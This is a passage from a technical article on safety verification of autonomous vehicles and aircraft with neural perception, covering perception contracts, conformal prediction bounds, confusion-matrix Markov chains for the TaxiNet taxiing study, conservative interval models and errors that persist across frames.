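A more serious problem is that the share of estimates within the contract doesn't give the share of runs that the safety proof covers. The proof doesn't apply to a run with even one estimate outside the contract. The 30 landings in the remaining conditions produced about 30,000 estimates, of which roughly 410 fell outside the contract, an average of nearly 14 per landing. All 30 landings were nevertheless safe, and 29 of them stayed within the states that the analysis had predicted. This is encouraging, but the evidence for safety here is the simulations rather than the proof, and 30 runs without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of nearly 10 per cent at the usual 95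 per cent confidence.

The table also shows that the share depends on where the samples come from. It was higher along simulated runs than in the fitting samples, by more than 20 percentage points for the drone. It could equally be lower in operation, and Li and colleagues note that their approach makes sense only if the sampling distribution stays the same after deployment.

### Using a contract during operation

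A contract gives the allowed estimates for each state. During operation, the system has an estimate but not the true state, so it can use the contract's preimage, the set of all states whose allowed estimates include the one received. If the contract allows errors of up to 2 metres and the network estimates that the aircraft is 5 metres from the line, the true distance is between 3 and 7 metres.

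Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, tried a version of this on a real quadcopter that had to land inside a 10-centimetre square around the centre of a landing pad. They trained a neural network to output an ellipsoid around each position estimate, penalising it for missing the true position and for making the ellipsoid large. On test data, the ellipsoid missed the true position in fewer than 0.2 per cent of cases. A controller that used the ellipsoids landed the quadcopter safely, while a baseline without them failed. However, the perception module was a conventional marker detector, and most of its error came from two sensors that were not synchronised. The experiment is therefore evidence that the idea works on hardware, but not that it works for learned perception.

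In September 2026, Miao and colleagues posted work applying the idea to learned perception in simulation. Their car follows another car and keeps its lane using LaneNet and the 2023 object detector YOLOv8. For each estimate, a Bayesian neural network (one whose weights are random, so repeated queries give different answers) produces a set of possible true states. The car then acts as if the riskiest of these were true, for instance the one where it is closest to the car ahead. The researchers prove that this keeps the car safe under two main assumptions, that the set always covers the true state and that any action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one.

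The 54 scenarios combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. The car was safe in all of them when it received the true state, but with real perception it was safe only in the nine with clear skies. The correction restored safety in 33 of the other 45, and the corrected runs took on average 2.8 per cent longer than runs with perfect perception.

On test data, the true state lay in the preimage 91.2 per cent of the time. Miao and colleagues found misses, where the true state lay outside the preimage, in the logs of all 12 scenarios that still failed after correction, and they attribute the failures to these misses. This is plausible, but almost 9 per cent of the test data were misses, so some probably occurred in the successful runs too. Nine of the 12 failures involved one controller, three involved another, and none involved the third, although perception and correction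 were the same for all three. The controller must therefore matter as well, either because controllers tolerate errors differently or because they steer the car into different states.

### Conformal prediction

In the contract experiments, the share of estimates inside the bound was measured after the bound was set. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that starts with the desired share. It uses past errors to calculate a bound that contains the next error with a chosen probability, regardless of the shape of the error distribution or how the network works internally.

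Let N be the number of errors that engineers have measured on labelled images, called calibration data, and let α be the failure probability they accept. The bound is the k-th smallest error, where

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 errors and a failure level of 5 per cent, k = ⌈100 × 0.95⌉ = 95, so the bound is the 95th smallest error.

This works because the next error, if nothing distinguishes it from the 99 already in the list, is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when added to them. It stays within the bound exactly when its rank is 95 or lower, which has a probability of 95 per cent (slightly more if some errors are equal). By the same formula, a 5 per cent failure level requires at least 19 errors, because with only 18, k would be 19 and there is no 19th error.

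The assumption that nothing distinguishes the new error from the earlier ones, called exchangeability, needs justification. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) defines exchangeability as having a joint distribution that stays the same under any reordering. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Ninety-nine errors from noon followed by one from sunset are not, because the sunset error is always last. Some conformal methods allow for this kind of shift if engineers know enough about it. Errors from consecutive frames of one video usually aren't exchangeable either, because errors in neighbouring frames resemble each other.

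The 95 per cent figure is also an average over possible draws of the calibration data. Some sets of 99 errors contain too few large ones and give a bound that is too low. For independent errors, about one set in 40 gives a bound that covers less than 90 per cent of future errors. With more calibration data, the coverage varies less from set to set.

### Average coverage and coverage in each state

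A conformal bound holds for 95 per cent of errors across the whole mixture of states in the data, but need not do so within any particular state. For example, the taxiing aircraft might be within 4 metres of the line in 96 per cent of the images and farther out in the other 4 per cent. If the bound holds for 99 per cent of the near images and none of the far ones, its overall coverage is 0.96 × 0.99, or just over 95 per cent. The guarantee is true, yet the perception error exceeds the bound whenever the aircraft is far from the line, where an error towards the wrong side is most dangerous.

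Engineers can compute a separate bound for the far images, or for any other group they choose in advance, as long as the group contains at least 19 images. Coverage within the group is still an average, so it could be poor at 7 metres and excellent at 5. Narrower groups contain fewer images, and hardly any two images come from exactly the same position. A claim about every state therefore needs a further assumption about how much the error can change between neighbouring states.

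### Single steps and whole runs

A similar problem arises over time. Suppose the bound holds with 95 per cent probability at each step of a 90-step run. If the errors at different steps were independent, the bound would hold at every step in only about 1 per cent of runs. If the error never changed during a run, it would hold at every step in 95 per cent of runs. The bound could even fail at least once in every run while still holding with 95 per cent probability at each step.

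*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) describes a "shield" that restricts an agent's actions based on a conformal set of possible true states. The shield's guarantee is local, so the researchers assess the agent's overall safety separately, using model checking to calculate the probability of an unsafe run in a finite model of the system.

One way to cover a whole run is to divide the allowed failure probability among its steps. By the union bound, the probability that at least one step fails is at most the sum of the steps' separate failure probabilities. If the total is to stay within 5 per cent over 90 steps, each step may fail with a probability of at most 0.056 per cent. The formula for k then requires at least 1,799 calibration runs, and with exactly that many, the bound at each step is the largest calibration error observed at that step. Geng and colleagues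 point out that such bounds become too wide to be practical for long runs.

Treating each run as a single item avoids the division. Engineers record 99 complete runs, note the largest error in each, and take the 95th smallest of these 99 numbers as the bound. The error in a new run stays within this bound at every step with a probability of at least 95 per cent. Neighbouring frames may be arbitrarily similar, because only the runs have to be exchangeable. If the bound for the invented aircraft is below 8 metres, the aircraft stays on the taxiway for the whole run with at least that probability.

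### Bounds that depend on the state

A single number for the whole run is wasteful when perception is accurate in most places and poor in a few. In December 2025, Geng and colleagues published a method that gives each region of the state space its own bound and still covers the whole run. It has four steps:

1. Divide the states into regions and divide the failure probability α among them.
2. For each calibration run, record the largest error that occurred while the system was in a given region.
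3. Apply the conformal formula to these numbers, region by region.
4. Compute which states the system can reach if the error in each region stays within that region's bound.

By the union bound, all the regional bounds hold throughout a new run with probability at least 1 − α, so the run stays within the computed states with at least that probability. A search algorithm chooses the region boundaries to keep the bounds tight where the system spends the most time and early in the run, when errors have the longest to accumulate. The search uses separate runs, because tuning the regions on the calibration runs would make those runs different from new ones.

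The researchers compared the method with an existing one whose bounds vary with time instead of state. In both case studies they aimed for 95 per cent coverage and tested the bounds on 2,000 further runs. One case study was Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to climb a hill. A network estimated the car's position from blurred images. With seven regions, the computed range of positions, summed over 90 steps, was 21 per cent smaller than with the best time-based bounds. The error bounds held in 95.2 per cent of the test runs, against 94.2 per cent for the alternative. Sampling variation of half a percentage point either way is normal with 2,000 runs. The computation took 256 hours instead of 48, and with only two or three regions the method did worse than the best time-based version.

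The other case study modelled a one-tenth-scale racing car that takes a corner using lidar. Here the state-based bounds were only slightly better than the time-based ones. The total area of the reachable states was 2.456 square metres, against 2.469 for the time-based bounds, and the guaranteed distance from the wall was about 21 centimetres, against 20. The state-based bounds held in about 97 per cent of test runs, more than the researchers had required, probably because the union bound is conservative.

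The guarantee assumes that new runs come from the same distribution as the calibration runs, with the same controller and spread of starting positions. It also assumes that the dynamics are known and that runs have a fixed length (90 steps for Mountain Car and 50 for the racing car). Geng and colleagues describe the blurred images as a test under distribution shift because they had trained the network on sharp ones, although the calibration and test runs contained the same kind of blur. The experiment shows that the bound can be valid even on images the network handles badly, if the calibration images are equally bad, but it didn't test blur that begins after calibration.

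A regional bound also need not hold at every state in the region. If only one run in 100 enters a certain region, the bound there could fail on every visit and use up only one of the five percentage points. Some regions contained no data, and the researchers suggest merging each with the neighbour that has the lowest bound. The guarantee for the whole run can still hold, because runs almost never enter these regions, but the number assigned to such a region isn't based on any error observed there.

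### What each kind of bound supports

| Evidence | What an argument can claim |
|---|---|
| Contract, with conformance established for all of S and E | Every run from S₀ under the conditions E is safe |
| Contract, with conformance measured on samples | At least a certain share of estimates lies inside, for data like the samples |
| Conformal bound on single errors | The next error is within the bound with 95% probability, for data like the calibration data |
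| Conformal bound on whole runs, with reachability analysis | The next run stays within the computed states with 95% probability, for runs like the calibration runs |

These claims differ most in what happens outside the bound. A worst-case contract, if true, leaves no such cases within its stated conditions, whereas a conformal bound leaves one case in 20 and doesn't limit how large the error is. For the invented aircraft, an error just above a 2-metre bound is harmless and an error of 11 metres is not, but both count as the same failure. The 95 per cent therefore measures how often the error stays within the bound, not how often the system is safe, which may be much more often.

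Engineers who already have thousands of complete runs could estimate the probability of an unsafe run directly by counting the unsafe ones. If 2,000 test runs were all safe, they could claim with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 0.15 per cent of such runs are unsafe. This claim is stronger than the conformal one and needs no model of the dynamics. The error bound is still useful because it shows where perception is weak and separates the perception analysis from the reachability analysis. After retraining the network, engineers can compare its new errors with the old bounds without repeating 256 hours of reachability analysis.

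Very rare failures are hard to exclude with either approach. The stopped-car example allowed about one crash in 10,000 approaches. A conformal bound with that failure probability needs at least 9,999 calibration runs, all exchangeable with the next one. A worst-case contract has no minimum number of runs, but it requires conformance in every state and condition, which none of these experiments established.

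## Error probabilities from test data: the TaxiNet example

A confusion matrix records perception errors in more detail than a bound, which only separates errors inside it from those outside. The matrix is a table with a row for each true class and a column for each class the network can report, and each cell counts the test images with that combination. Developers of neural networks routinely produce these tables, and Păsăreanu and colleagues derived the error probabilities in their closed-loop study from them. The method needs only the network's outputs, so it works for a network of any size.

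### From counts to probabilities

TaxiNet's estimates are continuous numbers, but a confusion matrix needs classes. The researchers therefore divided the distance from the centre line into five bins, each 3.2 metres wide (outer left, inner left, centre, inner right and outer right). They divided the heading into three bins of about 23 degrees each. For the 11,108 test images, the counts for heading were:

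| True heading | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 | 7,035 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 | 2,101 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 | 1,972 |

Each count divided by its row total gives a probability. For an aircraft that points straight ahead, the probability of a correct report is

4748 / (4748 + 2139 + 148) = 4748 / 7035 = 0.675.

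The other two probabilities in that row are 0.304 and 0.021. The network correctly classifies 96 per cent of the aircraft that point left but only 52 per cent of those that point right. The researchers think this may be due to the position of the camera.

Because each row has its own total, the probabilities don't depend on how many images of each heading the dataset contains, but the overall accuracy does. TaxiNet put 7,775 of the 11,108 images, or 69.99 per cent, in the correct heading bin, and the same network would have scored higher on a dataset with more left-pointing aircraft.

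### How the rows enter a Markov chain

A Markov chain is a set of states with a fixed probability for each step from one state to another. The next state depends only on the present one and not on how the system got there. To build such a chain, the researchers combined the error probabilities α with simple discrete models of the controller π and the aircraft's movement f. The probability of going from state s to state s′ is then

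P(s, s′) = Σ α(s, ŝ), summed over every estimate ŝ for which f(s, π(ŝ)) = s′.

In other words, you look for all the estimates that would make the controller send the aircraft to s′, and add up their probabilities.

An invented controller that uses only the heading shows how this works. If the network reports "straight", the controller does nothing. If it reports "left", the controller turns the aircraft one bin to the right, and if it reports "right", one bin to the left. An aircraft that already points right and turns right again has turned too far. The rows of the confusion matrix then become this chain:

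| Heading now | Next: straight | Next: left | Next: right | Turned too far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.675 | 0.021 | 0.304 | 0 |
| Left | 0.957 | 0.043 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | 0.516 | 0 | 0.377 | 0.107 |

After one step, an aircraft that started straight points to the right with probability 0.304, because the network classifies a straight aircraft as pointing left at that rate. From there it turns too far with probability 0.107. The probability of turning too far within two steps is therefore 0.304 × 0.107, or 3.3 per cent, and it reaches 10.0 per cent by the fourth step. All of this comes from turning too far to the right, because the single zero in the confusion matrix makes the probability of turning too far to the left zero in this chain.

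The study's own chain has 15 combinations of distance and heading, and its controller uses both estimates. A second confusion matrix supplies the probabilities for distance.

### The two safety properties

The researchers used PRISM, a program that computes probabilities in such chains, to calculate how likely the aircraft is to leave the taxiway (the 8-metre limit) and how likely it is to turn too far (the 35-degree limit). The aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead.

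They plotted the answers against the length of the run, with and without a runtime guard that rejects suspect images. The guard lowered both curves. A recalculation from the model code that Păsăreanu and colleagues published gives approximately these values:

| Steps | Leaves taxiway | Leaves taxiway, with guard | Turns too far | Turns too far, with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
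| 10 | 7% | 4% | 9% | 4% |
| 30 | 21% | 14% | 25% | 13% |

The researchers don't treat the one-in-five chance of leaving the taxiway as the risk for a real aircraft, where it would be alarming. The system steers only between neighbouring waypoints, so they consider a short run sufficient. Their industrial partner cared more about trends than exact values because the system was at an early stage. They also call the analysis "average-case" rather than worst-case. Its most practical result was probably the confusion matrices, which led the partner to retrain the network.

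The probabilities in the chain are estimates from a limited number of images, so the researchers also computed confidence intervals for the two answers using a tool called FACT. It takes the counts from the confusion matrices instead of fixed probabilities. For runs of four steps, the intervals lay below 4 per cent for leaving the taxiway and below 6 per cent for turning too far, at confidence levels from 95 to 99 per cent. FACT did not finish analysing longer runs within two hours, whereas PRISM handled 30 steps in less than a tenth of a second. The results for 10 and 30 steps therefore have no confidence intervals.

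Even at four steps, such an interval accounts only for sampling error. If the chain is a poor model of the aircraft, more images will narrow the interval without moving it closer to the true value.

### What the bins hide

Binning changes what counts as an error. Suppose the aircraft is 1.7 metres to the right of the line. If TaxiNet estimates 1.5 metres, it is off by 20 centimetres, but the confusion matrix counts a mistake because the bin edge at 1.6 metres lies between the two values. If it estimates 4.7 metres, it is off by 3 metres, but the estimate counts as correct because it is in the same bin as the true value. TaxiNet's mean error is 1.185 metres in distance and 7.86 degrees in heading, so many of its estimates probably fit one of these two cases.

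Each row is also an average over its bin. The outer-right bin, for example, extends from 4.8 to 8 metres. If most of its test images come from around 5 metres, the row describes the network's performance at about that distance, but the chain uses the same probabilities for an aircraft at 7.9 metres that is about to leave the taxiway. The network may well be worse there, since the researchers found that it performed best on the centre line. They attribute this to training images that mostly show an aircraft following the line.

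The Markov chain also can't represent how the real aircraft's next bin depends on its earlier movement. An aircraft that has just drifted into the outer-right bin is near the bin's inner edge, while one that has been drifting outwards for a while may be near the grass.

Finer bins would reduce all three problems, and the researchers list them as future work. But finer bins also need more data. The current 15 combinations of distance and heading have about 740 images each on average. Using the 101 distance bins from the finest version of their assumption-generation study would create 303 combinations, with an average of about 37 images each.

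### Distance and heading errors as independent

The researchers used one matrix for distance and another for heading, and multiplied the probabilities. This is correct only if the two errors are independent, meaning that a mistake about distance doesn't change the probability of a mistake about heading. They describe this approach as a simplification and note that a single matrix for distance-heading pairs would be more precise.

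Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) have since published some of those pairs in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*. Their excerpts from the joint counts for TaxiNet allow a rough check of independence. In bright pictures of an aircraft on the centre line and pointing straight, the network placed the aircraft in the centre bin 1,038 times, and in 44 of these cases (4 per cent) it reported the heading as left. When the aircraft pointed straight but was in the inner-left bin, the network wrongly placed it in the centre 87 times, and in 39 of these cases (45 per cent) it also reported the heading as left. Because the true heading is the same in both groups, independence would require the heading error rates to be about equal.

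This dependence may be harmless. If the aircraft is left of the line but is perceived as centred and pointing left, the controller will presumably turn right, which is the correct direction. The two errors partly cancel, and a model that multiplies separate probabilities would underestimate how often they occur together. Other pairs of errors could reinforce each other, and the same model would then make the system look safer than it is. The direction of the bias isn't obvious without the joint counts.

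A joint matrix would have 15 rows and 15 columns, or 225 cells, instead of the 34 in the two separate matrices. Many more of its cells would contain a zero.

### What the images have to represent

The numbers depend on the study's two assumptions about its data, a fixed distribution of images and independent test images.

The first assumption is stronger than it may look. The probability 0.675 is an average over whatever mixture of sunlight, shadow and weather the 11,108 images contain. It applies to an aircraft that meets the same mixture, and it may apply to no single taxiing run, since one run usually takes place in one kind of light. (Watson and colleagues later built separate models for bright and dark pictures for this reason.)

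The second assumption determines how precisely the counts estimate the error probabilities. If the images are frames from a few videos, the estimate of 0.675 might still be about right, but its confidence interval would be too narrow. This matters most for the errors with the smallest counts.

### Errors that nobody observed

The distance matrix covers 398 images of an aircraft in the outer-left bin, and TaxiNet classified none of them as right of the centre line. The formula for α gives 0/398, so this error has probability zero in the chain. It is also one of the worst errors the network could make, because a controller acting on it will steer the aircraft left, off the taxiway.

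What the 398 images actually support is an upper limit. If the true probability of the error were p, the chance of seeing no case in 398 independent images would be (1 − p)^398. This chance falls to 5 per cent when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/398) ≈ 0.0075.

So the data are compatible with any error probability up to about 0.75 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The zero in the heading matrix comes from 2,101 images, so the corresponding limit is 0.14 per cent.

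The difference between zero and 0.75 per cent matters more the longer the aircraft spends in the outer-left bin. The error can add at most 0.75 per cent multiplied by the average number of steps spent there to the probability of failure. An aircraft that starts on the centre line and makes a four-step run spends very little time at the edge, so the error adds very little. If the aircraft starts at the edge, the first step alone could add 0.75 percentage points. If the safety argument needs failure rates near one in 10,000, the unseen error could be larger than everything else in the calculation. To bring the upper limit down to that level, testers would need about 30,000 independent images from the outer-left bin alone, with no errors of this kind.

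All of this assumes that the 398 images are independent. If they came in groups of ten near-identical frames, they would count as about 40 independent images, and the limit would rise to 7 per cent.

The researchers take the zeros as a good sign, writing that the network makes no "blatant" errors, such as mistaking an aircraft on the left for one on the right. However, the distance matrix in the extended version of the study, by Păsăreanu and colleagues, shows that TaxiNet reported four inner-left images as inner right and four inner-right images as inner left. So the network does confuse left and right, though rarely. It may be less likely to do so further from the line, where the difference is easier to see, but that is a guess, and the chain includes it as a certainty.

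The researchers suggest that formal proofs could rule out such errors, but the proofs would need the missing mathematical description of what the camera sees from the outer-left bin.

The confidence analysis doesn't fix the problem either, because the researchers gave FACT only the transitions they had observed. A 95 per cent interval from this analysis therefore assumes that unseen errors never happen. In an appendix they put the missing transitions back, but the computation finished in only one case, the probability of turning too far within three steps. The small change in that result is reassuring about heading, but an aircraft starting on the centre line can barely reach the outer bins in three steps, so the test provides almost no evidence about an aircraft at the edge.

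A simple improvement would be to replace the zero in the chain with the upper limit and lower another probability in the row to compensate. The analysis would then include the dangerous path, with a weight justified by the data.

### The runtime guard

The guard is a set of rules, each of which lists conditions on the values of individual neurons in TaxiNet's last layers. The researchers extracted rules whose conditions tend to occur together with bad estimates, meaning those wrong by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. This is a strict standard for TaxiNet, whose mean errors are above both thresholds. The system can check the rules while the network processes an image, with little extra computation.

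If an image matches a rule, the system rejects it and reads the camera again. After a set number of rejections in a row, it hands over to a fallback, such as the pilot. Of the 11,108 test images, 9,125 (82.1 per cent) passed. The network reported the correct heading bin for 76 per cent of these, compared with 69.99 per cent of all images.

The two percentages also imply that the heading bin was correct in roughly two-fifths of the 1,983 images that the guard rejected. These rejections weren't necessarily mistakes, because some of the images probably had a poor distance estimate, or a heading estimate that was off by more than 5 degrees but still in the right bin.

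Păsăreanu and colleagues conclude from the lower curves that better accuracy translates into better safety. The calculation supports that conclusion for this guard and model, but the invented heading controller shows that it does not hold in general. Suppose developers corrected the network's output for all 148 images in which it classified a straight-pointing aircraft as pointing right. Heading accuracy would rise from 70.0 to 71.3 per cent, but the probability of turning too far within four steps would also rise slightly, from 10.0 to 10.1 per cent. This is because those errors turn the aircraft to the left, where the network classifies the heading well and the chain has no path to failure. Suppose instead that developers changed the output to "straight" for the 211 images in which the network classified a right-pointing aircraft as pointing left. Accuracy would stay the same, since the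 output would still be wrong, but the probability of turning too far would drop to zero.

The guard's effect was also uneven. In the inner-right bin, the share of correct distance reports fell from 65.8 per cent of all images to 62.8 per cent of those that passed the guard. An aircraft that spends much of its time slightly right of the line might gain less than average from the guard.

The model of the guard also simplifies by using one pass rate, 82.1 per cent, for every state, although the researchers note that a separate rate for each state would be more precise. A single rate cannot show whether the guard rejects far more images at the edge of the taxiway than in the centre.

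The model's assumptions about retries matter more. The system can read the camera up to ten times, each new image passes with the same probability regardless of the previous ones, and the aircraft stands still in the meantime. The probability of ten rejections in a row is then 0.179^10, or about 3 in 100 million, so the system almost never gives up. On a real taxiway, low sun that spoils one picture will probably spoil the next nine too. If retries never helped, the system would in effect give up at the first rejection, which happens in nearly one step in five. A moving aircraft would also travel some distance before the system got a usable picture.

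Handing over to the pilot doesn't count as a failure in either safety property. This is reasonable if the handover is safe, but the study doesn't model what happens afterward. If a guard rejected every image, the system would never violate either property, but it would also never taxi the aircraft. The error curves can therefore be interpreted only alongside the probability of a handover.

### Building caution into the probabilities

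Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) partly address two of the weaknesses above, sampling error and variation inside a bin. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, they replace each uncertain probability with an interval wide enough to cover both. They point out that the TaxiNet study allowed for sampling error but not for variation inside a bin.

Their example is a car that approaches a stationary obstacle and has to stop at least 5 metres before it. Perception has only two possible outputs, "obstacle" and "no obstacle", and the car brakes only when it detects one. The method has three steps:

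1. Divide the distance to the obstacle into bins and count the detections in each.
2. For each bin, compute a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion that covers the true value at least as often as it claims to. Divide the accepted failure probability among the bins, using the union bound again.
3. Fit a logistic curve, which is a smooth S-shaped curve, to the detection rate over all distances. In each bin, take the difference between the curve's highest and lowest values and extend the interval by that amount at both ends.

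The interval from step 2 covers the average detection probability over the test images in the bin. That average differs from the probability at any single distance in the bin by at most the probability's total variation within the bin. Extending the interval by the total variation, as step 3 does, therefore makes it cover the probability at every distance in the bin, regardless of whether the test images came from the near end or the far end.

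The intervals go into an interval Markov decision process, a variant of the Markov chain in which each probability may take any value in its interval and the next state may also depend on choices that the model leaves open. PRISM computes the lowest and highest probability of stopping safely. Cleaveland and colleagues prove that the true probability lies between these two values with at least the chosen confidence. Peper and colleagues also use interval models, and check them against data from a new environment.

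The proof assumes that the model of the car and its controller includes everything the real ones can do, and that the variation along the fitted curve is at least as large as the real variation in each bin. Cleaveland and colleagues report that the second assumption largely held in their experiments and leave its theory to later work. A smooth curve would miss a sudden dip in the detection rate, such as one caused by a reflection that blinds the camera at a particular distance.

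The method would treat the zero from the taxiway differently, by keeping the error in the model. If the event to count is "reported as right of the centre line", with five distance bins and an overall failure probability of 5 per cent, the Clopper–Pearson interval for the outer-left bin, with no cases in 398 images, extends up to about 1.3 per cent. Step 3 would widen it further. The 1.3 per cent is higher than the 0.75 per cent calculated earlier because all five intervals now have to hold at once.

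Step 3 makes the intervals less precise, especially for wide bins. In their first experiment, Cleaveland and colleagues replaced the detector with a random one whose true detection probability they knew. The probability followed a logistic curve, falling from 62 per cent at 30 metres to 50 per cent at 35 and 38 per cent at 40. For a bin that covers these 10 metres, step 3 adds about 24 percentage points at each end. Even with unlimited data, the interval would extend from roughly 26 to 74 per cent, about twice the width of the actual range. For a 2-metre bin around 35 metres, step 3 would add only 5 points at each end.

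Small bins widen the intervals from step 2, because each bin contains fewer images and gets a smaller share of the accepted failure probability. They also make the model larger and slower to check.

In the experiment, the computed range contained the true probability of stopping safely at every bin width. Without step 3, it did so only for very small bins. The ranges became quite wide for large bins, and the researchers leave narrowing them to future work. The range still contained the true value with 70 per cent of the widening, so this case did not need the full amount.

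The second experiment used a real network, YOLO11, in the driving simulator CARLA. The researchers collected 181,000 perception results from 500 slow approaches to a parked car. They then tested the braking system in 500 runs, starting from 50 metres away at 20 metres per second, and the vehicle crashed in 330 of them. For every bin width, the range from the full method contained the whole 95 per cent confidence interval for the true safety probability, while the result from a model that used plain detection rates, as the TaxiNet chain does, never did.

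This is good evidence against using detection rates without a margin, at least for this detector, but weaker evidence for the stated confidence level. The 181,000 results come to about 362 per approach, so they are far from independent, and the intervals from step 2 are probably too narrow. The widening for variation inside the bins may have made up for this.

A useful range for the failure probability is also easy to find when a system crashes in two out of three runs. For a system that should fail only once in 10,000 approaches, a range just one percentage point wide would be too coarse to distinguish an acceptable detector from one that is a hundred times worse.

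## Errors that persist from one image to the next

The Markov chain for TaxiNet and the interval models that followed it assume that a new error is drawn at each time step from the error probabilities for the current state, regardless of what happened at the step before. Peper and colleagues write this assumption into their system equations, where each time step t has its own environment condition e_t, drawn from a fixed distribution E. Under these equations, the sun could be low in one image, high in the next and low again in the third.

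On a real road or taxiway, the cause of an error usually lasts longer than a single image. Glare remains until the vehicle turns or the light changes, fog can last for hours, and a trailer's odd shape stays the same throughout the approach. Measurement errors also tend to persist. According to *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020), a perception system that overestimates a distance once can be expected to overestimate it again in the next reading.

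Abstractions that multiply error probabilities across images assume that the errors are independent. Worst-case contracts don't need this assumption, because their safety proofs hold even if the same wrong estimate occurs on every image.

### Five misses in a row

Suppose a detector gets five images of an obstacle, and the vehicle hits the obstacle only if the detector misses it in all five. In tests on single images, the detector misses 10 per cent of obstacles. If the misses are independent, the probability of a collision is

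0.1⁵ = 0.00001,

or one in 100,000 encounters.

Now suppose that 90 per cent of encounters happen in clear conditions, where the detector misses 1 per cent of obstacles, and 10 per cent happen in low sun, where it misses 91 per cent. The average miss rate is the same as before:

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.91 = 0.10.

But the sun stays low for the whole encounter, so the probability of five misses is

0.9 × 0.01⁵ + 0.1 × 0.91⁵ ≈ 0.062.

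That is about one encounter in 16, more than 6,000 times the first figure, and practically all of it comes from low sun.

The test score of 10 per cent fits both cases equally well. Testing more single images would make the score more precise but would not show which case applies. Testers could find out by keeping the images of each encounter together and counting how often a miss is followed by another miss. That happens 10 per cent of the time if misses are independent and 83 per cent of the time in the low-sun case.

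The two calculations differ in whether they average or multiply first. If condition e occurs in a share P(e) of encounters and has miss rate p_e, the independent model computes (Σ P(e) p_e)⁵, while the true probability is Σ P(e) p_e⁵. The true probability is never smaller than the independent model's result, and the two are equal only if the miss rate is the same in every condition.

When misses persist from one image to the next, the independent model can understate or overstate the risk, depending on which pattern of misses causes a collision. If a single miss were enough, the independent model would give a collision probability of 41 per cent and the low-sun model only 14 per cent, because low sun concentrates the misses in a few encounters.

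The stopped-car example assumed independent misses at a rate of 6.7 per cent, which gave a probability of 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ for the dangerous pattern of 14 misses. If one stopped car in 100 is of a kind that the detector misses half the time, and the other 99 have a miss rate of 6.3 per cent, the average is still 6.7 per cent. But the detector almost always misses the unusual car at least 14 times, so the dangerous pattern occurs in about 1 per cent of approaches.

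Salay and colleagues' template allows for persistent errors because each condition can have its own linking expression, the formula that relates errors in single frames to dangerous sequences. They discuss a detector that repeatedly misplaces an oncoming vehicle, so that the automated car misjudges the other vehicle's speed and turns left in front of it. They give precipitation as an example of a condition that could cause such a series of errors and so require its own formula.

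### A separate error model for each condition

Watson and colleagues developed a method in 2025 that builds persistent conditions into the Markov chain. When they divided the TaxiNet images by lighting, the network reported the correct heading bin for 91.25 per cent of the bright images but only 53.87 per cent of the dark ones. The 69.99 per cent for the whole dataset describes neither. The method works as follows:

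1. Experts list the environment conditions that matter, such as bright and dark.
2. For each condition, engineers collect test images, compute a confusion matrix and build a Markov chain from it, as in the original TaxiNet study.
3. They define scenarios. A scenario is one condition that lasts for a fixed number of steps, for example 20 steps in the dark.
4. They compute a summary of each scenario and chain the summaries in the order in which the conditions occur.

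The summary of a scenario consists of a matrix A and a column of numbers b. The entry of A in row i and column j is the probability that a system starting in state i finishes the scenario in state j without failing. The i-th entry of b is the probability that it fails on the way. For two scenarios in succession, the combined summary is

A = A₁A₂ and b = b₁ + A₁b₂.

The second formula means that the system either fails in the first scenario, or survives it and fails in the second scenario, starting from whatever state the first left it in.

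A small example in the paper has two safe states. From state 1, the scenario leads back to state 1 with probability 0.6, to state 2 with probability 0.2 and to failure with probability 0.2. From state 2, it leads to failure with probability 0.1. If the system starts in state 1 and the scenario happens twice, the probability of failure is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34.

For TaxiNet, Watson and colleagues combined two scenarios of 20 steps each. They also calculated a "pooled" version, redrawing the lighting at every step in the same proportions as the original dataset. The table gives the highest probability of failure for each of three kinds of start. In each case, the aircraft starts in the stated position with a probability of at least 90 per cent, and otherwise may start anywhere on the taxiway.

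| Lighting | Start on the line, pointing straight | Start near the line | Start at the far right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 | 0.099 | 0.215 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 | 0.371 | 0.452 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 | 0.570 | 0.455 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.613 |
| Drawn again at every step | 0.307 | 0.462 | 0.399 |

Even the 3 per cent in the first row comes mostly from the permitted 10 per cent chance of a bad start. The figures imply that an aircraft certain to start on the line, pointing straight, fails in less than 1 per cent of bright runs and at least half of dark ones.

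Dark conditions followed by bright ones are worse than bright followed by dark, presumably because the dark phase leaves the surviving aircraft further from the line.

The accuracy figures suggest that about 43 per cent of the images are bright. If 43 per cent of runs were bright throughout and the rest dark, about 33 per cent of runs would fail, which is close to the pooled figure of 0.307. Redrawing the lighting therefore causes a much smaller error here than in the five-miss example, where harm requires a rare coincidence. But an engineer who saw only the pooled result would not learn that the aircraft is fairly safe in one kind of light and very unsafe in the other.

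The second case study is a simulated model racing car that uses lidar. Its "environment conditions" are track segments (left turn, right turn and straight), and each scenario covers one segment in 30 steps. With perfect perception, the controller completes any sequence of segments safely, so all failures in the model come from perception errors. From a good starting position, the car fails in up to 6.9 per cent of runs with four right turns and 33.8 per cent of runs with four left turns. The failure rate is 51.4 per cent for a right turn, two straights and a left turn. One left turn after a right turn can be more dangerous than four left turns from a good start, probably because of where the earlier segments leave the car. Adding up a separate risk for each segment would miss this effect.

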